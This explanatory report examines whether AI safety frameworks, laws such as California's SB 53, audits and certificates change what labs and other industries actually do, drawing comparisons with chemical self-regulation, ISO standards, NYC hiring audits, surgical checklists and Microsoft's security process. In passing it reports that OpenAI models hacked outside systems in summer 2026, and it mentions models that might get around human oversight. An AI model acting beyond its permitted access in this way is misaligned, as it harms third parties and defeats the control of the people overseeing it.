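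Both sides describe senior staff who are each responsible for a particular risk, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. Constantin worries that no single team now sees all the risks, which could matter when risks combine, as cyber ability and autonomy did in July. OpenAI replies that one executive oversees all the work. That may be enough, but a head of safety has many other duties, and neither side says how many people did the work before and after the change.

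The reorganisation did not by itself break OpenAI's framework, which gives oversight of the process to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI carried out its August evaluation of Astra shortly after the reported break-up, which is fairly good evidence that it could still run the tests, at least for its most important model. It is weaker evidence that staff had time to look for risks that nobody had listed.

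### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years at the company. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, he wrote that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next leaves too little time for care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises his argument.

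Robinson mainly criticized OpenAI's culture. He argued that the company is too optimistic in expecting to fix problems as they appear, and that this approach will fail once AI agents can act on their own. He wanted labs to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, where overlapping protections keep one person's error from causing a disaster. He did not think new rules or legislation would be enough.

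OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices and slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026). It had recent examples of slowing down. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September and paused its most advanced training until two days before the essay appeared. Robinson could answer that these were reactions to problems that had already appeared, which is the approach he was criticising.

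Robinson is an unusually valuable witness because he helped produce the documents that outsiders use to judge whether OpenAI followed its framework, and he would have known how much time went into them. But his is one person's account, and a general complaint about pace doesn't establish that staff skipped any required test. His complaint could be right even if OpenAI completed every report on time.

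### Sixteen companies' promises to the White House

A critic, a journalist, a departing employee or the lab itself brought each of these cases to light. Wang, Huang and colleagues took a more systematic approach in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examining eight commitments that the White House first obtained from leading AI companies in 2023. The commitments, which include testing models before release, protecting model weights and reporting on models' limitations, are separate from the labs' own frameworks but cover some of the same work.

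The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on each. A company received a point if its own public documents showed it had met the indicator. The average score was 54 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only in July 2024 and the evidence ended that December. The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

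The researchers used only information that the companies had published about themselves, so these figures don't mean that companies kept about half of their promises. A company that had done the work but not described it scored zero, even though only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. A company could also gain a point by favourably describing work it had done badly, because the researchers excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis.

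Companies scored an average of 17 per cent on their commitment to protect model weights, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some may have neglected security, but companies also have good reasons not to publish how they detect insider threats. Some companies largely don't develop their own models, so the commitment hardly applied to them. The low scores show that the public can't verify the promise, which is a real failing, but they are poor evidence of how well companies protect the weights.

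Wang and colleagues say part of the difficulty is that the White House worded many of the commitments vaguely and created no way to monitor whether companies carried them out. For example, one indicator is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams, which it could claim after almost any reorganisation. The researchers recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, listing what they did about each and whether they would have done it anyway. None of the 30 indicators measures whether a company would have acted anyway, so even OpenAI's high score can't show that the commitments changed its work.

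## Do law, audits and certificates turn a framework into practice?

The White House got AI companies to make promises but did not arrange for anyone to check that they kept them. Several governments have since given safety frameworks legal force, and companies can pay outside auditors to certify how they manage AI. There is little evidence yet on how these laws or certificates affect engineers' work, but other industries have tried codes, certificates and compulsory audits long enough to provide some.

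### A chemical industry code without penalties

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the chemical industry's leading US trade association, started a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. By 1990 only 14 per cent of people viewed the industry favourably, down from 30 per cent ten years earlier.

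Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what firms had to organise but set no targets for results. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check the assessment, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

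King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. US factories have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987, so the researchers could compare emissions before and after the programme began, and compare members with non-members. Few studies of AI frameworks have had data for either comparison. King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms until 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and industry.

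The firms that joined Responsible Care were larger and better known than the others, and polluted more than was typical for their line of business. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but non-members accounted for most of the acceleration in improvement. After 1990 their yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rate rose by only about 2. A member could still have truthfully reported that pollution fell after it adopted Responsible Care.

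The programme may not have caused the members' worse performance. After 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms. That test is weak because few firms joined or left in those years. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, or made the easy reductions earlier. King and Lenox are confident only that they found no sign of members improving faster. Their main measure leaves out accidents and workers' safety, which the codes also covered.

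King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's own safety body, which an earlier researcher had judged highly successful. A government regulator backed the institute. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessments of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people who are independent of the industry and know enough to judge a firm's performance. They present this as a hypothesis because they had studied only one programme in detail.

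By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced the programme's old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the same article, Lenox attributed the industry's cleaner record mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. King writes in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes discipline their members through campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

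### What a certificate verifies

A certificate supplies the outside check that Responsible Care originally lacked. The best-known example in environmental policy is ISO 14001, a standard for how an organisation manages its effects on the environment. It covers policies, responsibilities and procedures and sets no limit on pollution. By 2011 hundreds of thousands of organisations had used it to improve their competitive position, according to Mil-Homens (2011), in *Labeling Schemes or Labeling Scams?*

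*Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) compared certified and uncertified facilities and found no significant difference in environmental performance overall. Certified facilities that had implemented the standard thoroughly did perform better than uncertified ones, but those that had implemented it poorly performed about the same. Both groups held the same certificate, so customers couldn't use it to tell them apart.

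This result is fairly encouraging about the standard but discouraging about the certificate. But facilities that implemented the standard well may already have been better managed, in which case the standard itself made less difference.

Boiral (2007) studied nine organisations certified to ISO 14001 and found that each had reinterpreted the standard to suit its own aims and constraints. What managers said about the system differed from how people behaved. However, Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2016), in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms’ Environmental Performance*, found that certification lowered toxic releases at the top 10 per cent of release levels among US makers of transport equipment. Their statistical method was designed to separate the effect of certification from the characteristics of firms that seek it. Certification may therefore help most where pollution is high.

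Some AI companies now hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, which applies the same approach to AI. An auditor can check that the required policy, staff and procedures exist, so a certificate is good evidence that they do. If the auditor also samples completed risk assessments, the certificate is some evidence that employees do the work.

The certificate is much weaker evidence about any particular model. An auditor of the management system wouldn't normally repeat the tests or decide whether the model was fit for release, so a lab could earn the certificate even if its tests missed a dangerous ability. Nobody seems to have repeated Aravind and Christmann's comparison for the AI standard, so it isn't known whether certified AI companies test more carefully than others.

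Certificates do less for the labs' catastrophic-risk work than for their computer security. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with AI laws, ISO 42001 appears only as an influence on its approach, but OpenAI cites certification under ISO 27001, an information security standard, as one way it validates its security controls. Outsiders have had decades to work out what good information security looks like, but far less time to work out what makes a good test of whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

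### New York City's hiring law

New York City went further and made audits compulsory. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to choose people for jobs or promotions. These employers must hire an independent auditor every year to test the tool for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, publish the results, and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but the city's law doesn't require any particular result.

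For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023 as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers confirmed that 18 employers had published an audit and 13 had published a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 (about 5 per cent) had published an audit.

The other 95 per cent were not necessarily breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially" assists it, for example because its score counts for more than any other factor. Two employers using identical software can have different legal duties because one gives the score more weight, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. An employer without a published audit might use no such tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, might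 still be looking for an auditor, or might have done the audit and hidden it. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell which of the employers without a published audit are breaking the law.

Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. OpenAI gave much the same answer in February 2026, when critics accused it of ignoring its own rule about safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. In both cases, the organisation that would have to do the extra work also decided whether the rule covered it.

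One employer told the researchers that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, to comply with the law. This was a change in practice, but it happened without anyone auditing the tool.

The published audits were also suspiciously good, with only 9 of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market would score below that, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer that publishes a poor ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. The maximum fine for not publishing is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 over a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more, so a cautious lawyer might well advise an employer not to publish a poor ratio.

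Enforcement did little to change that calculation. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department in charge relied on complaints, but the city's hotline staff misdirected 75 per cent of the state auditors' test calls. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

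Those 17 are only potential violations, and several may concern the same company. But both groups reviewed the same published material, so the department probably missed a lot. It had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and asking them to demonstrate their tools where appropriate.

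### What the new laws require of AI labs

California's SB 53 is the first US state law aimed specifically at the most advanced AI models. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). Large developers must publish and follow a framework, update it every year, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risks, and protect whistleblowers, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents.

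SB 53 leaves each developer to decide which tests to run and what result should stop a release. The state attorney general can seek a fine each time a developer fails to follow its own rules. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* lists other possible violations, such as failing to publish the framework or report an incident.

The bill was stronger at first. An analysis for the California Legislature lists amendments that cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, excused misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Another amendment narrowed some categories of critical incident to incidents that cause actual harm. Developers also no longer had to publish risk assessments for models they use internally, and instead send the state confidential summaries.

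How far SB 53 reaches into the labs' internal work became important in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked outside systems. The law didn't cover the hacks, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier, broader bill before signing SB 53.

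As of early December 2026, California doesn't appear to have fined any lab under SB 53, though the attorney general can investigate without announcing it. The law is less than a year old, so the absence of fines is weak evidence about how strictly the state will enforce it.

Whistleblowers may matter more than fines, because an employee may know that a team skipped a required test when no outsider does. According to Steptoe, SB 53 lets employees sue if they suffer retaliation. The legislature removed this protection for contractors, who may also do testing, when it amended the bill.

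New York's RAISE Act also requires leading developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has passed a similar law, and describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, so those states could copy its weaknesses as well as its strengths.

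The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how companies that sign it can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. It covers similar ground to the Californian law, but OpenAI's account of how it complies includes more continuing paperwork than that law seems to require. OpenAI writes a report on each covered model and considers at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable ones. It also assesses its framework every year, and if it finds that it hasn't adhered to the code, it must draft and carry out a plan to fix that. This last duty could affect engineers directly, because the company has to look for its own failures even without a complaint.

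### One company, two frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a separate document for regulators, although they could have submitted their existing safety frameworks. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May and described its older Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond the law.

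OpenAI designates the newer document as the framework that SB 53 requires. The state can fine a developer for breaking that framework, but it may not be able to fine OpenAI for breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary one. The two documents differ most clearly in what OpenAI promises to do about dangerous cyber ability.

| Situation | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
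|---|---|---|
| The model can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets | High: OpenAI must add safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access, and safeguards against the model's own harmful actions before large-scale internal use | Tier 2: no particular safeguard |
| The model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems | Critical: OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Tier 3: no particular safeguard and no rule to halt development |
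| Some risk remains after safeguards | The chief executive or a delegate decides whether to accept it | OpenAI won't release the model if the risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, which it judges for itself |

Both documents describe the two levels in nearly the same way, but the legal one doesn't link each level to a specific action. So critics couldn't use it to accuse OpenAI of omitting a required safeguard, as they did over GPT-5.3-Codex in February. OpenAI published the legal document less than four months after that dispute, but said it did so to comply with new laws, and the timing alone doesn't establish any other motive.

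The legal document is stricter in some respects. It covers events that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, far smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework addresses. It also covers the risk that a model manipulates people on a large scale, although OpenAI calls its approach to this "exploratory" and has set no tiers for it. Staff must write down why they consider a model's remaining risks acceptable and what conditions might make that reasoning fail. An engineer who later learns that one of those conditions has arisen would have good grounds to ask the company to reconsider.

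OpenAI applies the process to covered models that it has released, but to internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight. The Preparedness Framework's halt at the Critical level applies during development, before any release.

Gallagher makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's document, which she describes as significantly thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. She is a critic, but OpenAI's document also has risk tiers without binding safeguards. She also notes that Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 on the grounds that it would make every company spell out how it manages risk.

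Within two months of the separation, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Because the commitment was in the voluntary policy, the company didn't have to amend its legal framework. SB 53 restricts misleading statements, so a lab that pretended to follow its voluntary policy might still violate the law, but a lab that openly changes the policy faces much less legal risk.

### Does the law reward thinner promises?

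Gallagher argues that companies respond to binding rules by committing to as little as they can. Under SB 53, a lab that promises in its legal framework to run ten tests risks a fine for running nine, while a lab that promises "appropriate" tests can run nine and comply. The second lab may test just as carefully, but nobody could enforce its promise.

Gallagher also complains that the $1 million fine is too small to deter a company such as OpenAI, which she says was valued at $730 billion. If the fine is too small to make a lab keep an inconvenient promise, it is also too small to be the main reason a lab avoids making one. A lab may instead fear that an official finding against it would be publicized or used in a lawsuit. New York employers had a similar worry about publishing their audits. Lawyers may also write more cautiously than safety researchers, whatever the penalty.

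Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy whom Gallagher cites, considers SB 53's lack of prescription arguably a strength. He argues that the technology is changing too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead. OpenAI's experience gives this some support. It has had to replace its cyber tests as models became too capable for them, and a legislature would probably have taken much longer. SB 53 does allow for some revision. According to another analysis for the California Legislature, a state department must recommend every year from 2027 whether to update certain definitions in the law.

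Ball's argument is a good reason to keep particular tests and scores out of a statute, but a weaker reason to let a company leave them out of its own framework, which it can amend whenever the technology changes. The state could require each lab to link every capability tier to a specific safeguard, as OpenAI already does in its voluntary framework, and still let the lab choose both. Labs might then set their tiers so high that no model reaches them, so someone outside the company would have to judge whether the tiers were reasonable.

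Gallagher would give that job to an independent body. In financial reporting, a non-profit board of accounting experts writes the standards, a federal regulator oversees the board, and auditors check companies against rules the companies didn't write. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a version for AI in which the government sets the outcomes and licenses competing private bodies to develop the technical methods. No such institution exists for AI yet. AI researchers have also had much less time to agree on what makes a model safe than accountants had to agree on what makes a balance sheet sound.

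California may move towards outside checks first. *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that state lawmakers proposed in December 2026 to station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed AB 1, one of several AI bills that legislators introduced on 7 December, writing in *RTFB* (2026) that it would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place".

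An auditor inside a lab could see test logs, internal objections and the reasons for a release, none of which the students in New York could see. But the auditor would still need a definite rule to check the lab against. Gallagher expects Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its compliance framework, because she believes the company designed it to be easy to pass. At OpenAI, an auditor with only the legal document could find that staff had skipped the yearly assessment or failed to justify a release in writing, but could not fault the company for releasing a Tier 2 model without a particular safeguard.

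## What do surgical checklists and software security show about making rules stick?

Studies of AI and enterprise architecture frameworks seldom measure whether harm fell. Surgery and software security offer a better chance to compare a rule with its results, because hospitals record deaths and software companies record security flaws. Both fields also show that people can follow a rule on paper without getting much benefit from it.

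### A checklist in eight hospitals

The World Health Organization (WHO) surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud in three stages: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Before the first cut, for example, team members introduce themselves by name and role, confirm the patient's identity and the operation, and check that any antibiotics were given within the past hour. Like Madaio and colleagues' AI fairness checklist, the list is partly a way to start conversations.

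Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. They recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients before introducing it and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent (P = 0.003) and the complication rate from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent (P < 0.001). The P values mean that differences this large would rarely arise by chance if nothing had changed.

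The hospitals had a lot of help putting the checklist into practice. Each had a local leader and the support of its management. The researchers told each local leader where the hospital's care was deficient, sent a training video, held a teleconference and visited in person. Three hospitals also changed where patients received their antibiotics, because delays were common on the wards.

The researchers tracked six of the safety steps, including antibiotics and a sponge count. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2 to 56.7 per cent. So even in the study that made the checklist famous, teams missed at least one of these steps for more than 40 per cent of patients.

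At one of the poorer hospitals, it is fairly clear how the checklist could have helped. The share of patients who received antibiotics properly rose from 30 to 96 per cent, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent. The reason for the improvement is much less clear at one of the richer hospitals, where complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent even though teams already carried out all six steps for 94 per cent of patients and this figure didn't change. Better communication might explain it, but the researchers couldn't measure how well teams carried out the introductions and briefings.

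Something other than the checklist might also explain the improvement. Haynes and colleagues compared each hospital only with itself a few months earlier and had no control hospitals. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew researchers were studying them. The results were similar whether or not an observer was in the operating room, but this only partly rules that out, since staff could know about the study without seeing an observer.

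### Ontario's mandate

Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist quickly. In Ontario, the health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one, starting in July 2010. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, used this as a natural experiment, comparing operations at each of 101 hospitals during three months before the checklist and three months after it, with a gap around its introduction. The ranges in the table are 95 per cent confidence intervals, which show roughly how precise each estimate is.

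| | Eight hospitals (Haynes and colleagues) | Ontario (Urbach and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Size, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths before | 1.5% | 0.71% (0.66–0.76) |
| Deaths after | 0.8% | 0.65% (0.60–0.70) |
| Complications before | 11.0% | 3.86% (3.76–3.96) |
| Complications after | 7.0% | 3.82% (3.71–3.92) |
| Evidence of use | Six steps recorded for each patient | Hospitals' own reports |

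Neither of Ontario's changes was statistically significant. The odds ratio for death was 0.91 (confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03), so the data are compatible with anything from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise. A modest benefit would still matter, because if the whole observed fall was real, roughly 60 fewer patients died in the second three months.

But the Ontario data seem to rule out a benefit as large as earlier studies found. Urbach and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of three before-and-after studies, in which the risk of death after the checklist was introduced was 0.57 times the risk before (0.42 to 0.76). That range doesn't overlap with Ontario's, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference.

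### Did Ontario's surgical teams use the checklist?

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92 per cent of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least 98 per cent after that. A coordinator at each hospital, often an operating-room nurse, typically decided whether the team had completed it. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted these figures in an editorial published with the study, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. If he is right, the study measured the effect of requiring hospitals to report checklist use, which may differ from the effect of teams using the checklist.

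Urbach and colleagues accept that poor adherence might explain their result. The ministry didn't require formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals used a special intervention or educational programme. They also suggest that the earlier studies may have exaggerated the benefit, because staff knew about the research and because hospitals with good results are more likely to publish them. Nobody observed Ontario's operating rooms for the study, so it can't show whether the checklist itself doesn't work or teams recited it without paying attention.

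The patients differed too. Ontario's figures include many minor operations, and about a fifth of the procedures were on the eyes. In the four richer hospitals that Haynes and colleagues studied, the death rate fell only from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, which could have been chance. However, Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths even among emergency patients or those who stayed in hospital, who were at higher risk.

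A study of one Dutch hospital looked more closely at how faithfully teams followed a compulsory surgical checklist. Urbach and colleagues report that teams there fully completed it in only 39 per cent of operations. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds ratio for death was 0.23 (0.16 to 0.33) when teams completed it, 1.16 (0.95 to 1.41) when they completed part of it, and 1.57 (1.31 to 1.89) when they completed none of it. These figures probably overstate the benefit of completing the checklist, since a checklist is unlikely to prevent three-quarters of deaths. A team rushing to save a patient who is bleeding heavily may skip the list, and that patient is more likely to die anyway.

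Completion is also a crude measure, because a team can go through every item while the surgeon is thinking about something else. *Implementation of World Health Organization behaviorally anchored rating scale and checklist utilization* describes WHOBARS, a scale researchers have since developed to rate how team members behave during the checklist.

Some of the checklist's developers concluded that teams need help to change their behaviour. Berry, Edmondson and colleagues, in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, acknowledge that results across whole populations have been uneven. They offered hospitals in South Carolina a voluntary twelve-part programme, led by clinicians and executives in each hospital. Training does not guarantee better results, though. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes one by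 Tillman and colleagues (2013) of a US programme with team training, monitoring and coaching. The death rate was 0.9 per cent before the programme and 1.0 per cent after.

Scotland's experience is more favourable. Ramsay and colleagues (2019) found that the checklist was associated with a 36.6 per cent relative fall in surgical deaths, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. Deaths fell much faster while hospitals were introducing it than in earlier years. Patients who didn't have surgery saw no similar improvement, so a general improvement in Scottish hospitals is a less likely explanation. But the checklist was part of a national safety programme, and other parts of it may have helped surgical patients.

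A randomised trial could separate the checklist's effect from the effects of such changes. When Urbach and colleagues wrote, no randomised trial had shown that the checklist worked. Haugen and colleagues later ran one in two Norwegian hospitals, introducing the checklist to surgical specialties in random order. Complications fell substantially, but the overall fall in deaths was not statistically significant.

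Based on these studies, the checklist can probably reduce complications when teams use it properly. The studies give much less reason to expect a benefit from simply requiring hospitals to report that they use it.

### From a memo to a compulsory process at Microsoft

Microsoft had security staff before it had a compulsory security process. Lipner (2010) recalls in *The Security Development Lifecycle* that an early effort, the Secure Windows Initiative, assigned three programme managers to review Windows. Two worms (programs that spread by themselves), Code Red and Nimda, then exploited flaws in Microsoft's software. In January 2002 Bill Gates sent staff a memo on "Trustworthy Computing" that made security a company priority.

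Product teams responded with "security pushes", in which whole teams stopped their normal work to take training and to review and test old code. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, say that the pushes disrupted schedules and would have been much harder without active support from top management. The pushes were also rather improvised and came after much of the code had been written.

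Microsoft therefore spread the same work over the whole development process in its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), launched in July 2004, according to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*. By March 2005 the SDL was compulsory for about 90 per cent of products, Howard told Naraine (2005) in *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*. Engineers had to take security training every year, and the company tracked attendance up to vice-president level.

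Looking back, Lipner found it surprisingly easy to persuade executives. They had seen what attacks could do, and the security pushes had already produced results. He also admits the first version of the SDL was "pretty rough". Microsoft revised it every six months at first, then yearly from 2007, partly to allow more time for building tools and hearing from users.

### What an engineer had to do

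Suppose a team is adding a feature to an email program so that it displays pictures from incoming messages. Under Microsoft's process, the team does threat modelling during design. It lists what needs protection, such as the user's files, and the ways an attacker could get in, such as a picture from a stranger. It then works out how the attacker could do harm, for instance with a damaged picture that makes the program run hidden code, and chooses a defence.

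While writing the feature, the engineer is not allowed to use certain old functions in the C programming language. One of them, strcpy, copies text without checking whether it fits in the space available. Text that is too long spills into neighbouring memory, and an attacker can sometimes use this to take over the computer. Microsoft supplied a file that triggers an error if a program contains a banned function (Microsoft, 2012), so even an engineer who has never read the security policy finds out about the rule within minutes.

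The engineer must tell the replacement function, strcpy_s, how much space there is. Howard (2011) warns in *Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) Banned Function Calls* that an engineer who gives the wrong size can create the same flaw again. The ban makes mistakes less likely, but an engineer can follow it and still write dangerous code.

The engineer's team must also run tools that scan the code for common errors. Microsoft's *Phase 3* tells teams to file a bug for each warning that the SDL covers and to fix all the appropriate ones. Testers also use "fuzzing", which means feeding the program many deliberately damaged pictures to see whether any makes it fail.

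Lipner and Howard report that Microsoft's central security team considered threat modelling the most valuable of these steps. It is also harder to check than a ban on certain functions. A computer can count uses of strcpy, but it takes an expert to tell whether a team thought seriously about its attackers or just filled in a template. An AI lab's test logs also can't show how seriously a team thought about the risks.

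### Who could block a release?

Before release, the product had to pass a Final Security Review by a central security team, so the people who wanted to launch the product weren't judging their own work. The reviewers went through the threat models, the tool results and any security bugs that the product team had decided not to fix.

Microsoft's *Phase 5* gives a security advisor the power to withhold approval, in which case the project "cannot be released". The product team can fix the problem or appeal to senior management. To appeal, it must write a report with the advisor describing the risk and the reasons for accepting it. The report typically goes to the executive in charge of the business unit and the executive responsible for security.

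Executives could therefore still release an insecure product, much as OpenAI's chief executive can accept a risk that the Safety Advisory Group advises against. But at Microsoft the release stopped unless executives intervened. A team also failed the review immediately if it claimed, against the evidence, that the SDL didn't apply to its product. Under New York's hiring law, by contrast, employers decide for themselves whether they are covered.

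These documents set out the rules but don't record how often an advisor blocked a product. There is some evidence that the reviews changed decisions. Lipner and Howard say the first review had a significant impact on the settings Windows Server 2003 shipped with.

### Did the software become safer?

Microsoft's own counts suggest that it did. Windows Server 2003 was the company's first operating system to go through most of the SDL's steps, while its predecessor, Windows 2000, had gone through none. Naraine reports the numbers of security bulletins, the notices Microsoft issues when it fixes flaws. Microsoft later counted the flaws themselves over a longer period, and ITBusiness.ca gives its figures for Windows Vista, which followed Windows XP.

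| Measure | Older product | Newer product | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security bulletins, Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 | 62 | 24 | 61% |
| Flaws in the first two and a half years, same products | 84 | 49 | 42% |
| Flaws fixed in the first year, Windows XP and Vista | 65 | 36 | 45% |
| Flaws left unpatched in the first year, Windows XP and Vista | 54 | 30 | 44% |

Vista's measured improvement over Windows XP depends heavily on which version of XP is the baseline. Some users complained that it was unfair to compare Vista with the original XP, because Microsoft had greatly improved XP with an update in 2004. Compared with the updated version, Vista had 28 per cent fewer critical or important flaws fixed in a year, according to Computerworld's *Microsoft ballyhoos Vista's lower patch count*.

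The counts also include only flaws that someone found, so they depend on how hard people looked. A sceptic quoted in SC Magazine's *Microsoft Vista safer in first year than other operating systems* knew of no businesses or federal organisations running Vista, which gave attackers little reason to target it. None of the figures measures the damage attackers did to customers.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from making the process compulsory. Naraine reports that Microsoft issued 72 bulletins for all its products in 2002, 51 in 2003 and 45 in 2004. Most of that drop came before the SDL's launch in July 2004. The security pushes may have caused it, but the products also changed in many other ways between versions. Lipner and Howard, who had good reason to promote the SDL, called it "premature" to make conclusive claims.

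The case for the ban on dangerous functions is stronger because it doesn't rest on comparing whole products. Howard says Microsoft would not have needed to issue some of its security bulletins if engineers had avoided those functions, so for these flaws we know fairly well what following the rule would have done.

### The 2023 break-in

In May and June 2023, attackers linked to China got into email accounts at US government agencies and other organisations. A stolen digital key from 2016 gave them access to both consumer and business accounts, according to Global Relay's *CSRB says Microsoft security culture ‘inadequate’ after US government systems breached*. The US State Department noticed the intrusion and told Microsoft. The attackers took about 60,000 of the department's emails, according to Urgent Communications' *Microsoft Exchange state-linked hack entirely preventable, cyber review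 board finds*.

In 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body that investigated major cyber incidents, concluded that the 2023 Microsoft Exchange intrusion was preventable. It blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors and found that Microsoft's "security culture was inadequate and requires an overhaul" (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*). The board also found that Microsoft had given too low a priority to security investment and rigorous risk management, two decades after its product teams had stopped their normal work to focus on security.

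This is good evidence that a company's commitment to security can decay, but weaker evidence that engineers had stopped following the SDL. The attackers used a stolen key, and a ban on strcpy does not protect keys. Microsoft's business had also changed. Microsoft says it released products every two to three years in 2004, so a long review before each release made sense. A cloud service changes constantly, and its safety depends heavily on how staff run it after launch.

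Microsoft had tried to keep the SDL up to date. By 2010 it had a version for teams that release software continuously, with the most critical steps in every short cycle of work. More recently, Microsoft has described automated tools that scan code as engineers submit it, and reviewers who can block it. Engineers could carry out these steps faithfully while the company neglected risks elsewhere. In that case the problem was partly means–ends decoupling, because attackers moved to weaknesses that the established steps didn't address.

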